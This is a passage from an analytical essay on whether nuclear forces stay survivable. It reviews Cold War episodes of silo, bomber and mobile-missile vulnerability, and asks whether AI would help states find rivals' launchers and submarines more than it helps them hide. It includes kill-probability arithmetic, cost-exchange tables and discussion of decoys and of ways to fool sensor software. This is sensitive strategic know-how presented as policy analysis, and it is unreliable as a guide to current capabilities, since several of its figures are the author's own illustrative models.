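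The Soviet Union answered with many more missiles, harder silos, missile submarines and crews who could launch within minutes during a crisis. Wohlstetter dates the improvement to the mid-1960s, about ten years after the U-2 flights began. Leitenberg puts the end of the American advantage in the mid-1970s, once the Soviet Union had added warheads and hardened its silos substantially. The two dates are compatible because the Soviet Union could deter an attack well before it matched the United States.

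This escape was expensive for the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter found that Soviet strategic spending rose steadily, roughly in line with national income, while the American strategic budget fell by almost two-thirds. The United States was not trying to cancel the whole build-up. Kent's calculations had suggested that protecting most of the country against it would cost more than it was worth.

### American silos in the 1970s and 1980s

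The vulnerability of the Minuteman silos became a public issue in 1969, when Wohlstetter and John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, presented projections of it during the Senate debate on missile defence. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* that the latest Soviet missiles, accurate to 1,200 to 1,500 feet, could destroy 40 to 60 per cent of the American land-based force. If they were accurate to 600 feet, they could destroy more than 90 per cent by the mid-to-late 1980s.

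Accuracy here means the median miss distance. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within distance R, and its median miss distance is E, its kill probability is roughly

1 − 0.5^((R/E)²)

The 1978 estimates fit an R of about 1,000 feet, if the attacker sends two warheads to each silo and 85 per cent of them work:

| Median miss distance | Kill probability of one working warhead | Silos destroyed by two warheads, 85% reliable |
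|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | 27% | 40% |
| 1,200 feet | 38% | 54% |
| 600 feet | 85% | 93% |

The Air Force would have had to cut R from 1,000 feet to 400 to bring the last figure back to 40 per cent. At these pressures R is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the silo's strength, so the silos would have needed to be about 16 times as strong. During the 1970s the Air Force raised the strength of its Minuteman silos from 300 pounds per square inch to at least 1,000, which cut R by only a third.

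The United States never found a survivable land-based missile system that it was willing to pay for. The shelters for the MX would have cost more than $30 billion, and the Air Force was still developing the Small ICBM when the Cold War ended. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded that one part of the force could be vulnerable as long as the other parts were not. By the Congressional Budget Office's count, submarines carried about half of American strategic warheads, and bombers carried about half of the force's destructive power, measured by the area it could destroy.

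Leitenberg thinks most published estimates exaggerated American losses because they ignored uncertainties about how missiles would perform in a mass launch. The Congressional Budget Office warned that an attack expected to destroy more than 90 per cent of American land-based missiles had a 5 per cent chance of destroying only 75 per cent, which would leave 250 missiles instead of 100. By 1988 the Soviet SS-18 force could destroy an estimated 65 to 80 per cent, according to an article published by the Air & Space Forces Association. The Soviet Union had probably spent more on the threat than the United States spent on answering it, but it could destroy only one of the three American nuclear forces.

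### Soviet mobile missiles

The Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to worry about its silos, because it kept a larger share of its launchers and accurate warheads on land. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the existing Minuteman force could destroy no more than about 40 to 60 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missiles in a first strike, and that the MX would raise this to above 90 per cent. Supporters of the MX predicted that it would push the Soviet Union towards mobile missiles, and welcomed this because neither side would then gain by striking first.

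The prediction was right. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a single-warhead missile on a truck, in 1985 or 1986, and announced in 1987 that it had deployed the ten-warhead SS-24 on trains. According to the 1988 Air & Space Forces Association article, these deployments were "highly likely" a response to American counterforce, though there may have been other reasons. The Soviet Union had already developed a mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-16, in the early 1970s and had agreed in SALT II not to deploy it. The move to mobile missiles took seven years if the threat dates from the 1978 estimate, and about ten if it dates from the mid-1970s, when the Air Force was already planning much more accurate Minuteman warheads.

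The United States began working against the new missiles almost at once. In July 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack targets that could move, and according to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force. Three kinds of work followed:

- Intelligence agencies tried to map where the launchers went. A launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle and guards, and any of them might reveal its position by radio.
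- The Pentagon started a secret stealth drone, the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, to follow launchers over Soviet territory.
- The Air Force studied faster ways to aim its missiles at new targets. By 1988 it thought crews could redirect ten Minutemen in just under 12 minutes.

Western press reports said that the United States had located SS-24 trains by intercepting their coded radio signals, but the NSA's account of its work against mobile missiles is still secret. The drone was extremely expensive, and the Pentagon cancelled it after the Cold War ended. The public record therefore cannot show who would have won or who was paying more. By Li's figure for their reach, about three 100-kiloton warheads would have been enough to cover the area given by a satellite fix accurate to 5 kilometres, but only if the launcher stayed where it was.

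Mobile launcher crews also had to receive orders and report their positions, which could expose them to interception however many trucks the force had. In 1991 Iraq controlled its Scud launchers through landlines and couriers, which gave American listeners little to intercept but tied the launchers to major roads. A nuclear state that relied on landlines and couriers could be slow to order retaliation. It could let launcher crews fire on their own authority, but governments have been reluctant to do that.

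### China's small force

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and fielded its first missile able to reach the whole United States in about 1981. For the next 25 years, its intercontinental force consisted of about 20 liquid-fuelled missiles, which crews had to fuel before launch. The United States had enough warheads to aim dozens at each. China's first mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-31, entered service in about 2006, and its new silo fields appeared in 2021.

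China took far longer to respond than either superpower, partly because it had less money and weaker industry. It probably could have moved faster, but its leaders seem to have thought that a few missiles were enough as long as the United States doubted it could destroy them all. The United States spent far more on the forces that threatened China than China spent on its own, but it had bought most of them to use against the Soviet Union.

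Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, calculated that by then the United States and China were vulnerable to each other, but that the United States might still reduce the damage to itself under some conditions. In interviews, Chinese and American experts and former officials agreed that the two countries were vulnerable to each other but were unsure whether this would last.

### The five episodes compared

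| Force at risk | Threat visible | Answer | Fielded | Lag | Who probably paid more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers | 1953 | Polaris and Minuteman | 1960–62 | 7–9 years | United States (retaliating side) |
| Soviet bombers and early missiles | about 1956 | More missiles, silos, submarines, faster launch | mid-1960s | about 10 years | Soviet Union (retaliating side) |
| American silos | 1969 | None on land; reliance on submarines and bombers | accepted in 1983 | 14 years | Soviet Union (disarming side) |
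| Soviet silos | 1975–78 | SS-25 and SS-24 mobile missiles | 1985–87 | 7–12 years | unknown |
| Chinese silos | 1981 | DF-31 mobile missiles | about 2006 | 25 years | United States (disarming side), for forces aimed mainly at the Soviet Union |

In each case the retaliating side regained a survivable force or kept one elsewhere, but not always cheaply. In the two early episodes it probably spent more than the side that threatened it. Each response took at least seven years. The superpowers responded fastest and the poorest of the three countries slowest. The superpowers could pay for several large programmes at once and had often started work on the response before the threat was complete.

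### Action and reaction

If a rival answered every move to disarm it by strengthening its own force, the disarming side could never keep a lead for long. McNamara made the best-known statement of this idea in a San Francisco speech in September 1967. He said that a build-up by either superpower would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

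The mechanism depends on cautious planning. McNamara said in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that a defence secretary must plan for the worst plausible case. The United States therefore had 2,200 weapons on alert, although he judged that 400 delivered weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. A cautious Soviet planner could see this force, fear a disarming strike and build more missiles, which would make the next American plan larger. McNamara gave missile defence as an example, expecting the Soviet Union to respond to a heavy nationwide defence by adding enough offensive weapons to cancel it (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

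The same speech announced a smaller defence against China, whose intercontinental missiles American officials expected to appear in the 1970s. China did not deploy one able to reach the whole United States until about 1981, 14 years after the speech. By then the United States had switched the system to defending its missile silos, opened a single site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it the next year.

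Wohlstetter attacked the theory in two 1974 articles by testing the claim that American officials invariably overestimated Soviet forces and so built too much. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972. The Soviet force exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top in 42. On average, the number of missiles grew by at least twice as much as the secretaries had expected.

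The famous exception was the missile gap of the late 1950s, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to build intercontinental missiles faster than it did. Wohlstetter pointed out that officials in the same years underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe by about as much.

He also argued that a larger threat need not produce a larger response. McNamara had rejected a heavy defence of American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm it. A 1958 study had supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million to destroy those. Wohlstetter replied that half a million missiles would have cost more than America's national income, and that any government would stop long before building that many. Each state has other uses for its money, so one that expects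 to lose a round of the arms race may choose not to compete.

By most measures, the United States was not racing. Its strategic budget fell by about 8 per cent a year from 1961 to 1974. The area its weapons could devastate halved after 1960, although its number of offensive warheads rose by about half from the late 1950s to 1972.

The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes the long argument that followed. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, was one of Wohlstetter's main opponents. He compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill and urged the United States to try restraint.

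Wohlstetter's forecasts are strong evidence against habitual overestimation, but his figures stop before the MX, the Trident II missile and the expansion of the 1980s. His budget totals also leave out most spending on intelligence and communications, which a side planning a disarming strike needs to find its targets. The United States did sometimes react to Soviet programmes. Builder and colleagues report that the Air Force began Minuteman II in 1961 partly because of a large new Soviet missile and Soviet work on missile defence, and that similar concerns contributed to the 1966 decision on Minuteman III. Minuteman III's multiple warheads were meant partly to get through Soviet defences, but as they became more accurate they also threatened Soviet silos.

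The history therefore supports a weaker version of McNamara's claim. Both governments responded to threats to their forces often enough that neither kept a decisive lead, but they responded late, sometimes in a different part of the force from the one threatened, and sometimes not at all. The Soviet recovery of the 1960s depended on Soviet leaders choosing to pay for it.

### Was the balance fragile?

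Robert Jervis, Charles Glaser and other scholars developed the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that once two states can each survive an attack and retaliate, further competition between them is pointless. The superpowers kept competing anyway for more than 20 years. Brendan Green, a co-author of *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, tries to explain why in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). He thinks the competition was more rational than the theory allows, and gives three reasons:

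- **Technology.** A survivable force could become vulnerable again. Accurate warheads threatened silos, and the American navy had trailed Soviet missile submarines, so a lead in technology could produce real military gains.
- **Perception.** Leaders did not all believe in the stalemate. If Soviet leaders or American allies thought the balance mattered, an advantage could bring political benefits even if it would have been worthless in a war.
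- **Domestic institutions.** Each government was better at some kinds of competition. The Soviet Union could devote more of its economy to building missiles in large numbers, while the United States was better at improving them. Green argues that the Nixon administration used arms control to limit numbers and left quality mostly free.

Milne's archival study supports the second point. She found that neither government ever reached a lasting consensus that mutual vulnerability was permanent, and that both kept trying to escape it by building weapons or changing strategy. Unlike Green, though, she thinks the technical basis for a highly durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, and that the leaders who doubted it were too hopeful.

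The disagreement is about how effective an American strike would have been, and there is little evidence on this. Long and Green's evidence about tracking does not settle it, because the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads by the 1970s and even a very good strike would probably have left hundreds. Green's evidence shows more convincingly that Soviet leaders had reason to fear American progress than that the United States could have disarmed them.

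### Lieber and Press and their critics

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that the long stalemate was ending. Russia's force had shrunk and aged since the Soviet collapse, and its mobile missiles and submarines spent little time away from their bases. American warheads had become more accurate over the same period. Lieber and Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia at its normal peacetime readiness and found that the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range weapon. In a 2017 article, they extended the argument to other states, arguing that accuracy had weakened hardening and that better sensors were weakening concealment.

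In 2016, Glaser and Fetter accepted that the United States had a significant ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation, but thought it was unlikely to keep that ability as China deployed more mobile missiles and submarines. They also thought the benefits would be small, and that trying to keep the ability would strain relations and increase pressure on both sides to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Li and MacDonald studied radar satellites and likewise expected cheap countermeasures to defeat them.

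Events since 2006 favour Lieber and Press's critics on Russia. Russia began fielding a new mobile missile with several warheads around 2010 and a new class of missile submarine in 2013, and nobody now argues publicly that the United States could disarm it. China's expansion also fits Glaser and Fetter's forecast. But both buildups are consistent with much of what Lieber and Press wrote, because they had said that a rich enough state could pay to keep its force survivable. Russia's force was weak for more than a decade before its buildup, and China's for much longer.

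Lieber and Press also have a good historical precedent for their argument. Analysts in the 1950s who said the United States could not find Soviet bases were wrong because they did not know what intelligence agencies were collecting. Experts who now say mobile launchers and submarines are safe may be making the same mistake. Sceptics can answer that a bomber base does not move, so one photograph can be useful for years, while a truck's location is out of date within minutes.

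Lieber and Press and their critics are partly addressing different questions. Lieber and Press ask whether a disarming strike could work under the best conditions for the attacker, which matters to a state deciding how much to fear an attack. Their critics ask whether the attacker could keep that ability after the rival has had time to respond. A state can be right to expect countermeasures to succeed over 20 years and still be vulnerable for ten of them.

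### What the record can prove

Five episodes are a small sample. Even if one episode in four left a force permanently open to a disarming strike, five in a row would pass without that result about 24 per cent of the time. The five are also closely related, because four come from a single rivalry and involve many of the same weapons and officials.

The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly comparable in power. Most estimates put the Soviet economy between a third and three-fifths the size of the American one, and the Soviet government spent a much larger share of its economy on the military. China is the only case in which the disarming side was more than ten times as rich, and it also had the longest lag. One case cannot show that the wealth gap caused the lag, particularly since China's leaders may not have been in a hurry.

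Arms control also made survival cheaper. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept either side from combining a first strike with a large defence against the weapons that survived it. The SALT agreements limited the number of launchers, and SALT II would also have limited the warheads on each missile. Without those limits, the disarming side could have spent more, and the ratios might have been worse for its rival. But arms control sometimes blocked a cheap way to hide, as when SALT II kept the Soviet Union's mobile SS-16 missile out of service.

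The United States did not always press its advantage. McNamara stopped the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, and the American strategic budget was falling while the Soviet Union caught up. The drone meant to hunt Soviet mobile missiles lost its funding before anyone could see whether it worked. The Soviet recovery shows what a determined state can do against a rival that is cutting its spending, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the richer side tried as hard as it could.

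No state has launched a disarming strike on a nuclear rival. Leitenberg writes that declassified records show American commanders intended to strike Soviet nuclear forces pre-emptively, but that it is an open question whether civilian leaders would have given the order. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and no attack followed. Leaders may have passed up these opportunities because they doubted that a strike would work, feared even a few surviving weapons, or did not want a war with millions of deaths on the other side. Only the first two reasons would be evidence of how well the weapons were protected.

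## Whether AI would cheapen finding more than hiding

In the five episodes since 1945, no state's engineers suddenly became ten times as productive as its rival's. Pimpale argued in June 2026 that AI could produce a gap like that by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could automate most of the design, systems integration and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, cutting its costs to about a tenth. Rivals without such AI would still pay the old prices, so the cost-exchange ratio would shift in favour of the disarming side.

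In his illustration, AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 while a missile costs $1 million, so the ratio falls from 10 to 0.1. That is a hundredfold cut, but he argues for a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million and the ratio to 1, where neither side has the advantage.

### Can AI cut costs tenfold?

Pimpale's evidence is that aerospace manufacturing is largely office work, based on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development, which is mostly engineers' pay, takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Overhead, such as finance, legal work and contracts, takes 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is cost of revenues, the cost of making and launching what they sell.

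If AI made all research, development and overhead free, total costs would fall to 51 per cent of their old level at one company and 31 per cent at the other, which are cuts by factors of 2.0 and 3.2. For a tenfold cut, the cost of revenues would also have to fall by about 80 per cent at the first company and 68 per cent at the second. For the hundredfold cut in the illustration, it would have to fall by about 98 and 97 per cent.

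Pimpale reasonably replies that the price of the components a company buys also covers research and development. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for testing and development, a cost the maker spreads over few units.

A simple model shows how much this reply adds. Suppose a company spends a share c of its money on production, and a share b of that goes to suppliers whose costs divide up in the same way. If research, development and overhead became free at the company and at every supplier, the new cost as a fraction of the old would be

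c(1 − b) / (1 − cb)

The table assumes that half of the cost of revenues goes on components.

| What AI makes free | Cost cut, company with 28% R&D | Cost cut, company with 48% R&D |
|---|---|---|
| R&D and overhead at the company | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| R&D and overhead at its suppliers too | 2.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Half of everyone's remaining production costs as well | 5.8 times | 10.9 times |

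The last row allows for the production work that engineers do at desks, such as quality control and test planning. It shows a tenfold cut at one company, but only if AI does all the office work at no cost and suppliers of metal and propellant are as research-heavy as a rocket company. Those assumptions are generous, and a three- to sixfold cut fits Pimpale's figures better.

Research wouldn't become free either, because some of its budget pays for test facilities, propellant and hardware. In a longer essay, Pimpale accepts that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up a project, because the project would have to wait for people to run experiments. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that hasn't been sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

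Building more units would lower the price of each, but it would also shrink the share of that price that comes from development, the part AI can most easily remove. Suppose an interceptor costs $10 billion to develop and $5 million to build. In a run of 1,000, each costs $15 million, and making development free would cut that by two-thirds. In a run of 10,000, each costs $6 million, and making development free would cut that by only a sixth. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $22 million for an orbiting interceptor already assumes a run of about 30,000, so AI would have to cut the cost of building them to lower that price much.

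Robots could do some of that. Pimpale says his forecast doesn't need progress in robotics, but judging by his own figures, a tenfold cut probably does, unless office work makes up much of what the companies count as production. Costs may fall further for defence products than for commercial ones, since defence products require more documentation and staff with security clearances. Pimpale points out that an AI would need clearance only once.

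### Where a cost cut would change the result

If the disarming side's costs fall by a factor s and its rival's stay the same, every ratio falls by s. Applied to some of the marginal ratios from earlier decades and from the CBO's estimate, this gives:

| What the retaliating side adds | Ratio at old costs | After a threefold cut | After a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in separate silos (Kent's team, 1964) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
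| Second crews for submarines | 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Twice the dispersal area for mobile launchers | 13 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Missiles against orbiting interceptors | 560 | 190 | 56 |

A threefold cut in the disarming side's costs would be enough to turn the ratio against silos, but even a tenfold cut would not turn it against the wider dispersal of launchers. The table is too favorable to the disarming side because it applies the same cut to everything that side buys. Attack submarines come from shipyards and warheads from nuclear weapons plants, and the accounts of two rocket companies are little evidence of what either would cost.

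The rival's costs would probably fall too. Suppose AI brings costs down tenfold over T years, and the rival follows the same path L years behind. The leader's advantage at any time is then 10^(L/T). Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. With that lead and a ten-year decline, American costs would be only about 13 per cent lower than China's, relative to where each began. A three-year lead would give a twofold advantage. The leader gets the full tenfold advantage only if the rival's costs have not begun to fall by the time its own have finished falling.

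Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because AI that helps develop better AI would widen any gap and governments might stop researchers from carrying secrets between laboratories. But according to the think tank CNAS (2026), China's military has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems as those models improve. The idea that AI would help the leader alone fits a contest with Russia better, since Russia has no large AI industry. Pimpale expects Russia's armed forces to rely on openly available models several years behind the best. Pakistan and North Korea would probably rely on the same kind of models.

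Equal access to AI might still favour the disarming side, because the satellites, sensors and interceptors it buys need a lot of research. The retaliating side's cheapest measures are trucks, concrete, metal mesh and extra crews, which need very little. By making research cheaper, AI would therefore cut the disarming side's costs by more, though the retaliating side's missile submarines and new missiles also need a lot of research.

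The evidence that AI can do this work is much stronger for software than for hardware. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can finish, said in May 2026 that its existing tasks could no longer measure the strongest models reliably. Pimpale calls automated hardware design "more speculative" because leading models had poor visual abilities and often made mistakes in physical reasoning, which he blamed on a shortage of training data. He cites as progress that Anthropic is training models on electrical engineering and demonstrated 3D modelling when it launched Claude Fable 5, but a demonstration chosen by the company doesn't show that a factory could build the part. His June article cites no weapon or satellite that AI has already made cheaper, so the tenfold figure remains a forecast. The interceptors that twelve American companies plan to flight-test from 2027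 may provide the first useful prices.

### Why AI might help hiders more

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), who both worked at RAND, argued in *Military Deception* that most strategists were wrong about AI and that it would help hiding more than finding. Edward Geist later developed the argument in a book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for the opposing view that superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible.

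Geist and Blumenthal argue that armies have used deception so little because planners worked haphazardly and commanders disliked diverting resources from fighting, especially since a trick that the enemy sees through is worse than useless. Machine learning could make deception systematic. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes and another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. The method became famous for producing photographs of people who don't exist, but a state could use it to design false radar or radio signatures for a missile launcher.

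AI could also help a military produce sensor data that resembles nothing familiar. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-made picture that looks at first like a furnished room but contains no recognisable object. A military that arranged decoys, signals and real equipment to the same effect might leave an enemy's analysts and their software unable to interpret the data. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of such deceptions a "fog of war machine". According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the machines it describes combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception.

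The hider's main advantage is better data. It can measure its own launchers from every angle, while the finder has to learn from records that are noisy, incomplete and possibly false. The hider can even mix fake traffic into its genuine signals, so that the finder never collects a clean example. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) adds that a state can simulate attacks on its own forces to see which countermeasures work, but its enemy has to plan without knowing the results.

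Geist's other argument comes from computer science. Suppose a satellite photographs ten similar trucks, then ten trucks in the same area an hour later. There are 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the two photographs, and a third photograph raises the number to 13 trillion. Distance and speed rule out most matches, and a computer can quickly find the best way to match two photographs. No known method can do so in every case for three or more. Faster computers help less than one might expect, because each extra truck or photograph adds so much work.

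Lin points out that this argument applies to the worst cases, and that ordinary cases may be much easier. Lin also notes that an approximate answer can need far less computing than the best one if its simplifying assumptions are sound. An attacker could then make up for the approximation by using more warheads. If the software can only narrow a launcher down to one of two trucks, the attacker can fire at both, which doubles the cost of the attack but doesn't prevent it. The hider's best response is to create the worst cases deliberately, by driving similar trucks close together and mixing them up under cover.

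Deceiving a finder for one campaign is also easier than deceiving it every day for decades. The Allies had to mislead Germany about the landing site in France for only a few months. A nuclear state would have to keep its decoys convincing for as long as it relied on them, while its rival kept all its recordings and re-examined them with better software.

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) compares hiding with finding, among other contests, and gives similar advice. It recommends that the American military use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". This is not independent support, because RAND's list of Geist's publications (*Edward Geist*) includes the same report.

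### A race for invisibility

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled the contest between states that build nuclear weapons secretly and the inspectors and intelligence agencies trying to catch them. The search for submarines and launchers raises a similar question of whether AI helps one side more.

They give detection a starting score of 50 and evasion 20, and evasion grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection gains 5 points after three years and another 4 after seven. An early detection programme would instead add 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years. The table gives the year in which evasion overtakes detection, calculated from their formula, and their estimates of how many secret programmes would escape detection in ten years.

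| Doubling time of evasion technology | Evasion overtakes, normal detection | Evasion overtakes, early programme | Undetected programmes, normal | Undetected programmes, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | year 6.3 | not within 10 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | year 4.4 | year 7.2 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | year 1.1 | year 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In the fastest case, the early programme delays the hiders' lead by only about four months. If a hider's lead also encouraged more states to try, the expected number of undetected programmes would rise from 0.40 to 1.44 without the early programme, or to 0.90 with it.

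These results depend on the model's assumption that AI makes evasion improve faster while detection still improves in fixed steps. Allison and Herzog assume this because they expect slow international agencies to upgrade only after a crisis. They say the model is a way to structure the problem, not a forecast. The assumption fits inspectors better than a rich military hunting for missile launchers, which can update its software as often as it likes while its rival has to refit trucks and submarines.

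### Fooling the software

Small changes to an object can make image-recognition software misidentify it. In one well-known experiment, a program labelled a banana a toaster after researchers put a printed sticker beside it. Others have used patterned patches to hide cars from software that searches aerial photographs. Carefully designed noise can similarly change the label that sound-classification software gives to a recording. A navy could more simply play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

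These tricks are harder to use on a real launcher. Researchers usually know a lot about the program they are trying to fool, but a state would seldom have a copy of its rival's program. A patch has to work from many angles and in bad weather, and one designed for cameras may not work against radar. Engineers can also retrain a program on the patches that fooled it. If a decoy had an even chance of fooling each of five independent sensors, it would fool all five about 3 per cent of the time.

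The hider may be able to corrupt the finder's data. According to *Introduction*, the opening essay of a roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability, militaries everywhere have an incentive to attack an adversary's data collection, because poor data weakens AI. The essay also predicts that AI-assisted surveillance will put mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk", a much weaker claim than Pimpale's.

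### Which side gains, task by task

| Task | Side that AI probably helps more | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for launchers on land | Disarming side | Fairly high |
| Searching for submarines | Disarming side, by less | Low |
| Tracking a target once found | Disarming side, slightly | Low |
| Making decoys | Retaliating side | Moderate |
| Quieting submarines | Neither side clearly | Low |
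| Building interceptors | Disarming side | High on direction, low on size |

In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment agreed that AI is already good at searching through data. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could go through them at little extra cost, and it could learn to recognize China's launchers from pictures of them in parades. Winter-Levy thinks AI might make the area an attacker must search orders of magnitude smaller.

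Winter-Levy is much more doubtful about the sea. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached them. Commercial shipping is also making the oceans noisier. He accepts that AI might invent a detection method nobody has thought of, which is a reason for low confidence in either direction.

**Tracking.** Pimpale says that satellites could reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, and that underwater drones would have to follow it. He thinks these drones are now limited mainly by the difficulty of operating them without a crew, and AI could help with that. But it would not give a small drone the power it needs to keep up with a nuclear submarine. For tracking on land, Geist and Blumenthal reported in 2019 that software for combining sensor data worked fairly well in quiet conditions but quickly got worse in clutter and noise,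 which a hider can create. Software has improved a lot since then.

**Decoys.** Whether a decoy pays depends on how often it passes for a launcher. Suppose the attacker fires eight warheads at every suspected launcher, which is what Li's figures imply for one moving at 40 kilometres an hour, and a decoy costs $500,000. These are the cost-exchange ratios:

| Chance that a decoy passes as real | Warhead costs $3 million | Warhead costs $300,000 |
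|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Better software or cheaper weapons alone would leave the decoy worth buying, but the two together could make it a bad buy. The retaliating side can use AI to keep the chance in the first column high. It could observe its own launchers and decoys with its own sensors and use software to find the differences before a rival does, but it could not test them against sensors it doesn't know about.

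States also have cheap options besides decoys. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention netting over roads and driving launchers faster, neither of which requires a state to match its rival's technology.

Software that can detect a signal 3 decibels fainter loses its advantage if the submarine becomes 3 decibels quieter or the water around it 3 decibels louder. AI could help engineers design quieter propellers and machinery, the kind of research-heavy work that Pimpale expects to become cheap. But a navy would have to rebuild or refit its submarines to use those designs, while its rival could install new software on existing hydrophones. Noise-makers are cheaper than refits, though they might show roughly where a submarine is.

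**Interceptors.** Pimpale thinks AI could bring a constellation of about 100,000 orbiting interceptors well within a superpower's normal defence budget. The satellites last about five years, so replacing them at the Congressional Budget Office's price of $22 million each would cost $440 billion a year, or 46 per cent of American military spending in 2025. If the price fell threefold, the annual cost would be about $150 billion. If it fell tenfold, the cost would be $44 billion, or about 5 per cent of that spending. His claim depends almost entirely on how far the price falls.

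By Lair and colleagues' figures, the constellation would have one interceptor in range for each of about 400 missiles like those at Hami, or for about 85 if China used faster-burning ones. China would need new missiles for that, which AI could also make cheaper to design. AI would do less to help interceptors tell warheads from balloons in space, because software can use only the differences that the sensors record.

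The disarming side would also find it harder to know whether its AI worked. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that nobody can test a first strike on the real target in advance. The United States could rehearse against its own trucks and submarines, but this would not show whether China had a countermeasure that the United States had never seen. Lalwani doubts that a president would act on an AI system's finding that it had located every Chinese weapon. A state that hides its weapons only has to hide them well enough to maintain that doubt, even if its rival's sensors are much better than the hiding state realises.

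## Whether the retaliating side could adapt in time

Even if hiding stays cheaper than finding, the retaliating side has to hide its weapons before the attack comes. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, those states are vulnerable until they adapt.

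Suppose the disarming side takes B years to build what it needs, the rival notices after n years, and the rival's adaptation lag is a years. A window opens if

B < n + a

and stays open for n + a − B years, or longer if the disarming side finds a way round the rival's answer.

In a hypothetical case, the satellites, interceptors and weapons for a disarming strike would normally take six years to build, and AI cuts this to two. The rival notices after one year. It can change how it operates existing forces within six months, but new hardware takes five years. The last two rows show what happens if the rival notices later.

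| Build time | Rival notices after | Window before operational changes | Window before new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1 year | none | none |
| 2 years | 1 year | none | 4 years |
| 2 years | 1 year 9 months | 3 months | 4 years 9 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6 months | 5 years |

At the old pace, the retaliating side's new hardware arrives just as the threat is complete, but at the new pace it arrives four years late. Until then, the retaliating side has to rely on operational changes, and even those will come too late unless it notices the threat within 18 months.

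AI might also speed up the rival's engineers. If it cut their five years of work to 20 months, the same threefold gain, the window before the rival's new hardware arrived would shrink from four years to eight months. Some gap would remain because the rival started a year later. A rival can avoid this by starting before it sees a threat, as China may have done with its silo fields.

### Which answers are quickest

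The times in this table are rough estimates for a state that already has the designs, factories and spare warheads it needs.

| Answer | Time to take effect | How long it can last | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more submarines to sea and disperse launchers | Days to weeks | Weeks or months at full stretch | Tired crews, warheads on public roads |
| Add stored warheads to existing missiles | Months to two years | Indefinitely | More handling of warheads |
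| Build decoy launchers | One to two years | While they stay convincing | Little |
| Build silos and missiles to fill them | Four to six years | Decades | Little, unless crews must launch on warning |
| Build submarines | Seven to 15 years | Decades | Little |

China's silo fields fit the fourth row. By the Pentagon's count, China had loaded about 100 of the 320 silos four years after researchers first saw them.

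Dispersal would help the retaliating side most in the short run. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike is most feasible "out of the blue" in peacetime, when launchers are in their garrisons, bombers are on their bases and the attacker has only a few submarines to find. If the state sends out its launchers and puts a second submarine to sea, the attacker has to find many more targets.

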